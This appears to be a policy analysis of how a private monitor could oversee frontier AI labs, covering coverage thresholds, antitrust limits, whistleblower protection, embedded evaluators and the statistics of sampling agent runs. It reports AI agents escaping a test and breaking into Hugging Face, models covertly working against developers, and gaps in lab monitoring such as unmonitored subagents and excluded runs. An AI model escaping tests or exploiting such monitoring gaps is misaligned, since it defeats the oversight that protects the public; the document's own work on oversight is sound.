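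Meta may not want to join anyway. Mark Zuckerberg thinks competition and liability already give each lab enough reason to act safely (Thomas, 2026, *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*). He expects labs to fall behind if they neglect alignment, meaning whether a model does what people intend. His example is Muse, an AI model that Meta held back "for several months to focus on safety and security" (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*) without asking its competitors to wait too.

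The Muse delay shows that a lab can slow down alone. Liability is a weaker restraint because it works slowly and only where somebody can trace the harm. Thomas notes that Meta, without admitting wrongdoing, had just agreed to pay up to $18bn to settle claims by US states that it designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. Both products had by then been on the market for more than a decade. A break-in that never leaves Meta's own network would produce no lawsuit.

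Zuckerberg calls outside evaluation "industry best practice" and wants a larger and more varied group of evaluators. A monitor could therefore offer Meta a separate contract for the same tests that SAFA's members take, with the same right to publish the results. Meta would have no say in the rules, but readers could still compare its models with those of SAFA's members.

xAI is a different case. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's essay, but his company is not one of SAFA's three founders. Meta and xAI's parent, SpaceX, have both promised to hire auditors under the White House Accord, but nothing in the published milestones obliges them to use one that SAFA has certified.

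No current plan would cover Chinese labs. Amodei's proposal starts with companies in democratic countries and leaves China to a later agreement between governments. The state newspaper China Daily called this a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. A monitor could still cover some of the Chinese labs' work, because several of them release open models that it could download and test without permission. It would learn nothing about models they use only internally.

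### Revenue, computing or capability

A protocol needs a test for who is big or dangerous enough to cover. Existing laws offer two examples. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> mathematical operations, with heavier duties for those whose yearly revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500m. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's figure.

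A threshold based on capability would cover any developer whose model can perform a particular dangerous task. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's analysis, gives the example of exploiting software vulnerabilities without human help at a certain success rate. The table uses a hypothetical threshold of this kind, which covers any developer whose model can break into a realistic test network in at least half of its attempts. No developer has published a result on such a common test, so the last column is a judgement based on public events.

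| Developer | Revenue over $500m | Training over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Breaks into the test network |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In | Probably in; figure not public | Almost certainly in, after Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, Google | In | Probably in; figures not public | Probably in; both have had models escape tests |
| Meta | In | Out for Llama 3.1 (2024); not known for Muse | Probably in, for the same reason |
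| SpaceX (xAI) | In, counting the whole group | Probably in; figure not public | Not known |
| Alibaba | In, mostly from online shopping | Not known for its latest models | Not known |
| DeepSeek | Not known | Out for V3 (2024); not known for its latest models | Not known |
| Cohere, Mistral | Not known; both are private companies | Not known for their latest models | Not known |

Revenue is the easiest figure to check at a listed company, but it doesn't measure the risk from the company's AI models. A revenue test would cover Alibaba because of its shopping business, even if its models were harmless. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3bn by April 2025 but had no product to sell, so the test would have missed it however powerful its models were.

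Computing is closer to what matters. For a standard language model, a common approximation is:

operations ≈ 6 × (parameters used for each token) × (tokens of training text)

Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, using roughly 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That is nearly four times the EU's threshold and well under half of California's. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, below both thresholds.

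Outsiders can do these calculations because Meta and DeepSeek published the inputs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish them for their leading models, so a computing threshold would depend on companies' own reports and be hardest to check at those most likely to exceed it. A monitor could compare those reports with data centre records. For example, 20,000 chips that can each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, running at 40% of that speed, would take about 145 days to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If a lab used that many chips for that long but reported a smaller total, it would have to explain what they were doing for the remaining time.

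Even an accurate figure can mislead, since a developer can train a cheap model on the answers of an expensive one and get much of its ability. Basing coverage on capability avoids that problem, but somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether the rules apply to it, so a lab that tests carelessly would stay outside the rules longest.

It is sensible to use more than one threshold. The amount of computing developers use could determine whose models the monitor must test, with the threshold set low enough to include efficient developers. The monitor could also have to test the models of any developers that have a serious incident, regardless of how much computing they use. The test results would then determine which safety duties apply. Revenue is best used only to set fees.

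### Training and testing as well as release

A protocol limited to released models would have covered at most about 5% of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in. According to Holland & Knight, there were about 1,200 agents, of which roughly 95% ran an internal OpenAI research model and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. The protocol would have left out the roughly 1,140 agents running the internal model, even though they were in the same test as the other 60 and exchanging messages with them.

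OpenAI ran that test itself. If it had instead sent the research model to a testing contractor, and the agents had escaped from the contractor's computers, the public would have faced the same danger. But the model would have been unreleased, the servers would have belonged to another company, and people outside OpenAI would have been the first to notice. A rule about "the lab's systems" or "the lab's staff" would not have covered the escape either.

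The reporting clock should start when anyone working for the lab, including a contractor, discovers the incident. Otherwise, if the contractor noticed the break-in on a Monday and told the lab on Friday, the lab could report it the following Monday, a week after the discovery, and claim to have met the hypothetical 72-hour deadline. Labs would have to write this rule into their contracts, along with duties to keep logs and admit the monitor's staff.

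Coverage should follow the model wherever it runs:

| Activity | What the protocol should cover |
|---|---|
| Training | Runs above the computing threshold, and any run in which a model can use outside tools |
| Testing | Every test of a covered model, whoever runs it |
| Internal deployment | Models that write code, manage other agents or hold passwords to important systems |
| Release | New models, and large upgrades to old ones |

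Coverage of internal use needs some such limit, because a lab's staff may use hundreds of versions of a model and most are unremarkable. Trusted evaluators should not be exempt from the rules on testing. If the monitor runs dangerous tests itself, it could let a model escape as easily as a lab could, so a government body or another evaluator should examine the monitor's test systems.

### Whose work and messages supervisors may see

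A supervisor investigating a late incident report needs to know who noticed the problem, whom they told and what those people decided. The answer may be in an engineer's chat messages or in a note from an executive who wanted to wait until after a product launch. Monitoring that covered only the safety team would miss the executive's note.

Coverage is better defined by people's involvement in a decision than by their job title. The monitor could read the work messages of anyone who trained, tested, secured or approved the model involved in an incident, including contractors and the chief executive, but only for the period of the incident. It would have no general right to read a lab's messages. Medical records, personnel records and legal advice would be excluded, as would personal accounts unless someone had used them for the work under review.

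Customer data is harder to handle because logs of an agent's actions may also contain a patient's records or a company's source code. In most cases, supervisors can start with a record of which commands the agent ran, which addresses it contacted and when. The lab would first remove names and the text of conversations. If the record looked suspicious, a small team could ask to read the relevant passage on the lab's own computers without taking a copy.

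This leaves the lab in control of the filter, and the lab could remove evidence by accident or on purpose. Supervisors could test the filter by placing invented incidents among the logs and counting how many get through. Some business customers have agreements under which a lab keeps no record of their conversations. In those cases, the protocol should require labs to keep at least a record of the agent's actions, since otherwise supervisors would have nothing to inspect.

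### Legal protection for staff who speak to a monitor

Imagine an engineer at a testing contractor who sees a lab's model break into another company's server. The lab fails to report it, so she tells the monitor. California has a law written for AI whistleblowers, as part of SB 53, but it would probably not protect her, for several reasons:

- It covers employees of the developer whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. She works for someone else.
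- It protects warnings about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1bn in damage, and reports that a developer has broken the law itself. A late report under a private protocol may be neither.
- It protects disclosures to the state attorney general, to federal authorities and to certain people inside the company. It does not mention a private monitor.

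An older California law protects employees more generally when they report suspected violations of law to a government agency, but breaking a voluntary protocol isn't necessarily illegal. Federal trade secrets law has a similar gap. It gives people immunity for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, but not for disclosing it to a nonprofit's supervisor.

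European law covers more people. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, and it protects contractors' staff as well as employees. But it mainly protects reports to employers and public authorities, and public disclosures in some circumstances, so a private American monitor would still not be a recognised channel.

Labs could fill much of this gap by contract. Each would promise not to punish anyone for speaking to the monitor, and not to enforce a confidentiality agreement against anyone who does. The promise should appear in every employment contract and bind the lab's contractors too. If it appeared only in the agreement between the lab and the monitor, a dismissed engineer might be unable to sue to enforce it. Legislators could protect staff better by adding an approved monitor to the list of bodies to which they can report with legal protection.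 Until they do, a worried employee at a Californian lab would be wise to see a lawyer before speaking to the monitor, and to consider reporting to the attorney general as well.

### Companies that stay outside

One objection to a voluntary protocol is that careful labs will take on its burdens while others gain from staying out. People in the industry take this seriously. In July 2026, senior employees at several labs signed a statement that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They asked the US government to support a worldwide effort.

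How much a lab gains by staying outside the protocol depends on the rule. Suppose a new model would bring a lab an extra $20m a day. A rule requiring three weeks of testing before release would postpone $420m in sales. A rule requiring incident reports might cost the lab $2m a year for a small team to write them. Few labs would give up an advantage with customers or insurers to save $2m, but many would seriously consider it to avoid postponing $420m in sales.

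The monitor can reduce the larger cost by testing at the same time as the lab's own staff. If the lab already spends two weeks on its final checks, the rule adds one week of delay and costs $140m. Testing in parallel requires early access to the model, which labs will grant more readily if they trust the monitor to keep their secrets.

Some labs might want an escape clause in case a company outside the protocol released a dangerous competitor. This is risky because every lab can point to some rival that is catching up. If the labs insist on such a clause, it should release them only from the waiting period. They would still have to report incidents and admit supervisors, whom they would probably need most when they were hurrying.

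Free riding also harms monitoring less than it harms a slowdown. If Meta stays out, supervisors can still find out whether OpenAI has broken its promises, but they cannot protect the public from Meta's models or DeepSeek's. A private AI monitor will have this problem as long as membership is voluntary. FINRA does not have it with brokers because US law requires nearly all of them to join.

### Rules that keep competitors out

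The opposite worry is that a protocol will cover too many companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that heavy rules would help Anthropic and other established companies because new ones could not afford to comply. It puts the cost of Anthropic's evaluation contract with Accenture at $1bn over five years. If that is right, one lab is spending $200m a year on one evaluator, more than the hypothetical monitor's $120m budget for all six labs. A rule that required every developer to buy something similar would put most small ones out of business.

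李 also reports concern within the industry that SAFA could become an entry barrier, and that developers of open models would find it hard to take part in writing the standards. A rule can exclude these developers without mentioning them. If the protocol required developers to be able to switch off every copy of a released model, no developer of an open model could comply, since nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. There may be a good safety argument for such a rule for extremely dangerous models. But Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to models they keep on their own servers, would benefit commercially from the rule whether or not the argument was good.

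Companies have used safety standards in this way before. In 1980 the maker of a plastic electrical conduit asked the National Fire Protection Association, a private standards body, to approve the product in its electrical code. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost 394 to 390. The plastic conduit maker sued one of the steel conduit makers, Allied Tube, under antitrust law, and the US Supreme Court upheld its victory in 1988. The association's members also included honest safety experts, but the voting rules let one side of the market outnumber them.

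A monitor can guard against this by keeping small developers' duties light until their models show dangerous abilities, and by giving them the standard tests for free. It should publish the evidence for each rule and let an excluded company appeal to people who don't work for its competitors. A small company whose model is dangerous would still carry the burden, and it should, because a break-in is no less harmful when the developer has only 50 employees.

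### What antitrust law allows

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to Holland & Knight, courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing and bare limits on output, without examining their effects. They judge most other kinds of cooperation by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

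An agreement among labs to slow down is risky under antitrust law because it looks like a limit on output, and good motives may not be a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous. Holland & Knight contrasts a joint promise to slow development with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each lab sets its own timetable. The research agreement is much easier to defend.

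Sharing information about threats is safer still. In 2014 the Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that companies could normally exchange technical details of cyber attacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests this policy as a model for AI, but warns that it may not cover discussions of capabilities, training investment or release dates. Applied to a monitor, the distinction would look roughly like this:

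| Information | Other labs | The monitor |
|---|---|---|
| A new attack method, or a flaw in a shared tool | Yes | Yes |
| An incident report | Yes, after removing business details | Yes, in full |
| Test results for an unreleased model | No | Yes |
| Release dates and training plans | No | Only where a rule requires them |
| Prices, costs and customers | No | Only what it needs to set fees |

Labs can still violate antitrust law when they share information through a monitor. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a case against Atlantic City casino-hotels that had allegedly given private prices and occupancy figures to the same software company and followed its recommendations. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) contrasts this decision with a 2025 ruling in favor of Las Vegas casinos by the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California.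 A monitor that collected each lab's release plans and then advised all of them to wait until March would invite the same accusation. The monitor should apply a published test to each model separately and let each lab choose its own release date.

Subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini have already sued over Amodei's proposal. They filed a proposed class action in California on 18 September against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies agreed to slow AI development and so made paid subscriptions less valuable. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a lab slowing down by itself. Their evidence includes the public replies that Altman, Musk and Hassabis gave to the essay on the day it appeared. A written protocol with common delays would give future plaintiffs much stronger evidence of an agreement than public praise for an essay does.

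The labs have asked for different amounts of protection. Amodei wanted a waiver only for "certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. But Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Altman said that OpenAI doesn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, describes a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff that would exempt only the sharing of threat information.

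American officials have shown little support for the broad version. Andrew Ferguson of the FTC said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who oversees antitrust at the DOJ, thought existing law could accommodate safety work and offered to meet any lab with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who held the antitrust post under President Biden, also said that genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies.

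Agency guidance would suit a monitor well. SAFA's founders could describe their plan to the DOJ and ask for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The letter would not stop private lawsuits, though Mondaq notes that courts can find agency guidance persuasive.

Federal law also gives standards bodies some protection. Courts must judge them under the rule of reason, and the damages they might owe are limited if they notify the authorities. This protection doesn't extend to the companies that take part. To qualify, a body must have open procedures, a balance of interests, due process and a way to appeal. A SAFA in which three labs wrote the rules alone would have trouble meeting those conditions, so the founders have a legal reason to give Cohere, Mistral and the open-model developers a real vote.

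## Giving supervisors access inside a lab

A rule about internal models or contractors' tests does little good unless supervisors can check whether the lab has followed it. Suppose a lab tells the monitor every quarter that it tested its newest model before staff began using it, that it reported its incidents, and that its monitoring software covered all its agents. (This software, often itself an AI model, reads what agents do and flags anything suspicious.) The monitor would need different evidence to check each of these claims.

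| The lab's claim | Records | Systems | People | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We tested the model before internal use | Dated test results; the log of when staff first had access | The copy the lab tested and the copy staff use | The engineer who ran the tests; the manager who approved internal use | Staff used the model before the tests ended, or used a later version that nobody tested |
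| We reported our incidents | Incident log; flags from the monitoring software; reports sent to the monitor | The filters that discard some flags | Staff who review flags; security engineers | An incident with no matching report |
| Our monitoring covered all agents | A list of every agent's runs; the rules that decide which ones the software reads | The live software, so that supervisors can send test activity through it | Engineers who maintain it; teams whose agents run on unusual systems | A run with no monitoring record |

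Supervisors checking the testing claim need to compare dates and also confirm that staff are using the copy the lab tested, because a lab may keep training a model after testing it. They can do this by comparing digital fingerprints. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and it changes when any part of the file changes. Labs adjust their models often, so many fingerprints will differ for harmless reasons, and the protocol would have to state how large a change to a model requires a new test.

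Paperwork cannot fully confirm the claim about incidents, though a single unreported break-in would refute it. Supervisors should start with the flags from the software, because the incident log contains only what somebody decided to record. A later filter can also discard a flag before anyone reads it. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Anthropic has acknowledged that it has not extensively evaluated the summarising and human-review stages of its process, and that it sometimes changes the filters without measuring what they then miss.

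A claim about coverage can be accurate but misleading. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of its agent traffic went unmonitored, yet its monitoring software did not run on the security tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. In March 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitoring software and found that it missed subagents, which an agent starts to do part of its work. METR described another flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

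Some evaluators want to organise all embedded work around claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators set out to verify or falsify what developers claim about safety. A companion piece, *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), lists four things a developer should be able to claim about the danger that a model covertly works against it:

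- Training did not encourage the model to subvert its developers.
- Strong tests found no tendency to do so.
- No model attempted it during internal deployment.
- The lab would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

This may be premature. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that labs do not yet make standard claims that outsiders can cleanly verify, and that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. (Cotra works at METR but was writing in her own name.) Her objection applies much more strongly to a lab's claim that tests found no such tendency than to its claim that it reported its incidents. A shared protocol can rely mostly on factual claims like the one about incidents. But supervisors who checked only those claims would miss dangers that no rule yet covers, so they also need some freedom to look around.

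### From querying a model to reading its training records

Privileged access comes in several depths, and more access to a model is not the same as more access to the company.

| Access | What a supervisor can do | Use for the three claims |
|---|---|---|
| Querying a model over the internet | Set it tasks, as a customer would | None; it shows only what the model can do |
| Querying a version without the usual refusals | See what the model could do if its safeguards failed | Repeating some of the lab's tests |
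| Examining the model's internals | Measure activity inside the model, or retrain it | Testing whether the lab's results hold up |
| Reading internal documents | Compare the lab's conclusions with unpublished evidence | All three, if the documents are complete |
| Employee-level access | Search live systems, watch tests and question staff | All three |
| Reading training records | Look for the cause of a model's behaviour | Judging whether the lab has fixed what led to an incident |

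*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* found that most outside evaluations so far have used the first two kinds of access. With only these, an evaluator could thoroughly assess whether a model would help somebody build a weapon and still not know whether staff had been using the model for a month before the tests.

Training records matter most after an incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the bad behaviour and whether the lab's planned fixes would address the cause. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

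METR's experience suggests that deeper access leads to firmer conclusions. In February and March 2026 it assessed the risk from AI agents inside four labs, with access to their most capable internal models. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says the breadth of the work and the depth of access let METR estimate an upper limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. METR wrote the report for its donors, who would welcome that conclusion, but the explanation is plausible.

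*Frontier AI Auditing*, the paper AVERI published at its launch, defines four AI Assurance Levels that grade audits by how much confidence they deserve. According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, each level from AAL-1 to AAL-4 involves more access and a wider assessment than the one below. An AAL-1 audit examines a system for a limited time. The Decoder says this is roughly current practice, in which outsiders do a little testing with restricted access. At AAL-4, which The Decoder calls "treaty-grade", verification is continuous and would hold up even if the company tried to deceive its auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

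How much a monitor should trust a lab's honesty depends on what it is checking. An auditor who takes the lab's records as genuine can check a testing date quite well. But a lab that hid a break-in would have a strong reason to hide the records too, so the check for unreported incidents needs some resistance to deception from the start, even if the rest of the audit is at AAL-1.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

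Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR. The company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions, but some of the evidence behind them could help malicious people or reveal commercial secrets, such as how much computing power it uses. So it is letting evaluators see that evidence and publish their reasoned conclusions.

Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the six METR staff have desks, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. Such sharing could be as valuable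 as the hardware, since people in a fast-moving company often know about a problem long before anyone writes it down.

Reuters says METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models (the design of the networks), while UA.News says Anthropic can remove these from METR's reports. The difference matters because a supervisor who has read a secret document can take it into account.

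A supervisor could usually check when a lab reported an incident without seeing its models' architecture. But withholding the architecture could matter a great deal if a lab adopted a new design that made a model's reasoning unreadable, because much monitoring software works by reading that reasoning. One of the most important facts about the lab's safety would then also be one of its most valuable secrets. A person familiar with the labs' negotiations told Reuters that this overlap between intellectual property and evidence of risk is a main cause of disputes.

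Excluding legal material is reasonable, since a lab that showed privileged papers to outsiders might lose the right to withhold them in court. But a lab can ask its lawyers to run an incident investigation and then treat much of the result as privileged. A shared protocol should therefore require labs to keep a factual record of every incident, separate from any legal investigation.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covered. Other evaluators' terms depend on their place in the three tiers that Anthropic is developing:

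| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator known to be in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Middle | More information | Without approval, apart from redactions that the evaluator can challenge publicly | None named |
| Highest | Close to an employee's | Similar to the middle tier | METR |

METR worked on much weaker terms until then. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on one internal document, and Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The review came out five days after Anthropic announced the new arrangement, but METR had agreed to do the review before the announcement.

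A veto does harm even when the lab has never used it, because readers see only the reviews that the lab allowed and cannot tell whether there were others. The new terms remove that doubt for METR but not for SecureBio.

### Whether six people are enough

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks that Anthropic's comparison with resident bank examiners weakens the company's case. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks have teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Krell expects six people with employee-level access to spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of documents an employee receives. In audits of large computer systems, he has seen two auditors find real problems in the areas they had time to examine,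 but they didn't get to the rest.

A simple calculation supports him. If the six did nothing but read incident records, each reading 20 a day for 220 working days, they would get through 26,400 in a year. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly already investigating tens of thousands of incidents.

Bank examiners don't read everything either, though, and six people could probably check a short list of claims each quarter. Krell would rather have the arrangement than not. He calls it a pilot and wants Anthropic to enlarge the team as its models become more capable. A shared protocol could set the team's size by a formula, such as one more supervisor for every fixed increase in agent runs, so that nobody has to ask the lab to admit more supervisors.

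The difference from banking is legal as well as numerical. US law lets federal examiners look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. It also lets a bank show them privileged documents without losing the right to withhold those documents from others. A contract with METR could not give Anthropic that last protection for its own privileged documents.

The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed terms for all developers. According to Reuters, it asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. METR has also proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour to assess a model's alignment. Thezvi reports that METR had asked OpenAI to let it analyse internal incidents, such as the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI instead offered a pilot on one training run, which it acknowledged in a footnote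 was "less expansive" than METR's proposal.

METR has a good reason for its broader request. If a lab chooses which training run outsiders examine, it may choose one it already understands well, even without meaning to. Incidents give the evaluator a starting point that the lab did not choose.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* would settle such disputes with a default. Evaluators would receive any additional information they requested unless the lab had a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to tell them. A monitor could go a little further by publishing how many requests each lab had refused, broken down by type of reason. A lab that refused 40 requests in a quarter when its competitors had refused three would then be expected to explain the difference.

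### Six days at OpenAI

The first outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in had problems with time and records, even though its question was narrow, its investigators were experienced and the lab wanted answers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a total of six days of work at OpenAI's premises. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra were METR staff, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit.

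According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the assessors had planned to spend two days at the lab. The material included roughly 1,300 transcripts, each of one agent's work, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. To finish just the message board in six eight-hour days, three people would each have had to read more than two entries every second. The assessors gave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. This AI analysis cost about $400,000, close to what AVERI planned to spend on one employee for a year.

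The investigators also could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. An estimated 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because systems had restarted or runs had ended early. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators reviewed did not reliably match what the agents had done.

Being in the building did help the investigators, who could ask staff how OpenAI had put the data together. When the first set of transcripts turned out to have limitations, they requested a fuller one. They reported that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what their text noted.

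During the same summer, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks to test its monitoring software. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. Visitors on a short project usually have to leave before they can check the repairs.

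Findings also go out of date. Labs continually change their agents and monitoring software, so a clean report from March is weak evidence that a lab would get another in September. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* therefore recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. A permanent team would also be better prepared for a break-in, because its members would already have their passwords and legal agreements and would know where the lab kept its records.

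### How many records supervisors must read

Even a permanent team would have to rely on samples. Suppose that 1 in every 100,000 agent runs breaks a rule. (A run is one agent's work on one task, from start to finish.) If supervisors choose *n* runs at random, and *p* is the share of runs that break the rule, then:

chance of including at least one breach = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If one run in 100,000 contains a breach, supervisors who read 50,000 runs have about a 39% chance of finding any breaches. They would probably find none, even though a lab with 10 million runs a year would have about 100. They would need to read about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

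The formula assumes that whoever reads the runs always recognises a breach. If the reader catches only a share *d* of the breaches in those runs, *p* has to be multiplied by *d*. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* cites an experiment by METR in which monitoring software caught 52% of bad behaviour on average without access to the agents' reasoning, and 80% with it. Those rates might not carry over to a real lab.

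| Runs in the sample | Reader catches every breach | Reader catches 80% | Reader catches 52% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 39% | 33% | 23% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 55% | 41% |
| 300,000 | 95% | 91% | 79% |
| 600,000 | Over 99% | 99% | 96% |

A rule that gives supervisors access to the agents' reasoning can therefore cut the number of runs they would need to read for a 95% chance of catching a breach from about 576,000 to about 375,000.

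People could not read 300,000 runs. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours, or about 14 years of one person's work. AI readers are much faster, but they raise false alarms. If one wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless runs, supervisors would have about 300 false alarms to investigate in a sample that contained, on average, three real breaches. A team of six could manage that many, but a false alarm rate of 2% would give them 6,000.

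A larger sample cannot make up for runs that the lab leaves out of the pool. Suppose every breach happened during security tests, and the lab's list of runs omitted those tests. Supervisors would have no chance of finding a breach, whether they read 50,000 runs or 5 million. The omission could be unintentional. An honest engineer at OpenAI who drew up the pool from the monitoring software's records would have left out the Hugging Face runs.

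Supervisors should therefore draw the sample themselves from a complete list and check that list against records the lab keeps for other reasons, such as the computing records that could also expose an understated training total. If the listed runs account for only 80% of the computing that agents used, the lab has to explain the other 20%. METR has found that labs differ in how thoroughly they track their internal use of computing, so this check would work better at some labs than at others.

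A random sample of all runs is also an inefficient way to find rare events when supervisors have some idea where to look. Suppose the lab has 10 million runs and 100 breaches, and 80 of the breaches are among the 100,000 runs in which agents could reach important systems. A random sample of only 5,000 runs from that group would have a 98% chance of including at least one breach. But supervisors may be wrong about where the danger is, so they should also check some of the other runs.

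A monitor that finds no breaches in a sample should also report how many there could still be across all the lab's runs. Finding none in 50,000 runs is consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to about 6 in 100,000. At a lab with 10 million runs a year, that would be up to about 600 breaches a year.

### Keeping several labs' secrets apart

A shared monitor would hold information from direct competitors, and its staff would learn what each was building, whereas an evaluator that works with one lab can expose only that lab's secrets. Reuters reports that AI companies already worry that people embedded in their offices could take proprietary information to rivals.

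METR has already handled confidential information from several labs at once, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the exercise behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR says it wrote a private report for each company, and that the companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public version but had no editorial control. All four agreed to this, so competition between labs does not rule out a common examiner. But a permanent monitor with employee-level access would see far more, and would need to separate the labs' information more strictly.

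The obvious way to protect labs' secrets is to give each lab a separate team. If a monitor splits 30 supervisors into five teams of six, and two senior reviewers see the work of every team, eight people know each lab's secrets instead of 30. METR already keeps its team at Anthropic apart from its other researchers. However, the Google team would not notice that a fault it found had also appeared at OpenAI last month. The senior reviewers would have to catch that, working from summaries that leave out business details.

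A monitor that reads documents on site doesn't need to hold copies of most of them. Other fields have long worked this way, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* collects some of their experience. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, its team works in a lockable room with read-only access to the bank's systems. In American patent cases, one company's experts may read a competitor's source code on a secured computer but not copy it, and a log records every inspection. If companies that are suing each other can do this, labs that have agreed to a common protocol should be able to as well. When the METR and Redwood researchers tested the monitoring software at OpenAI, they worked with escorts and used OpenAI devices that "never left the premises".

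The paper also suggests that labs log evaluators' activity and compare it with the agreed scope. A log would help catch a supervisor who was looking up a rival's training methods for a friend. But a lab that watched the searches live would learn what supervisors suspected and have time to prepare an explanation or alter a record. A better arrangement is for the monitor's security officer to watch the log live and the lab to receive it only after the inquiry ends. The lab's security staff could still get an immediate alert if someone tried to copy a large amount of data.

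Supervisors who use AI to read a lab's logs could leak the lab's secrets, depending on where the model runs. If they used a model on OpenAI's servers to read Google's logs, Google's secrets would pass through a competitor's computers. If they used Google's own model, it might share the blind spots of the agents it was checking. An open model running on machines inside Google's offices would avoid both problems, but it would probably miss more than either of the other models, so supervisors would need to read a larger sample of logs to compensate.

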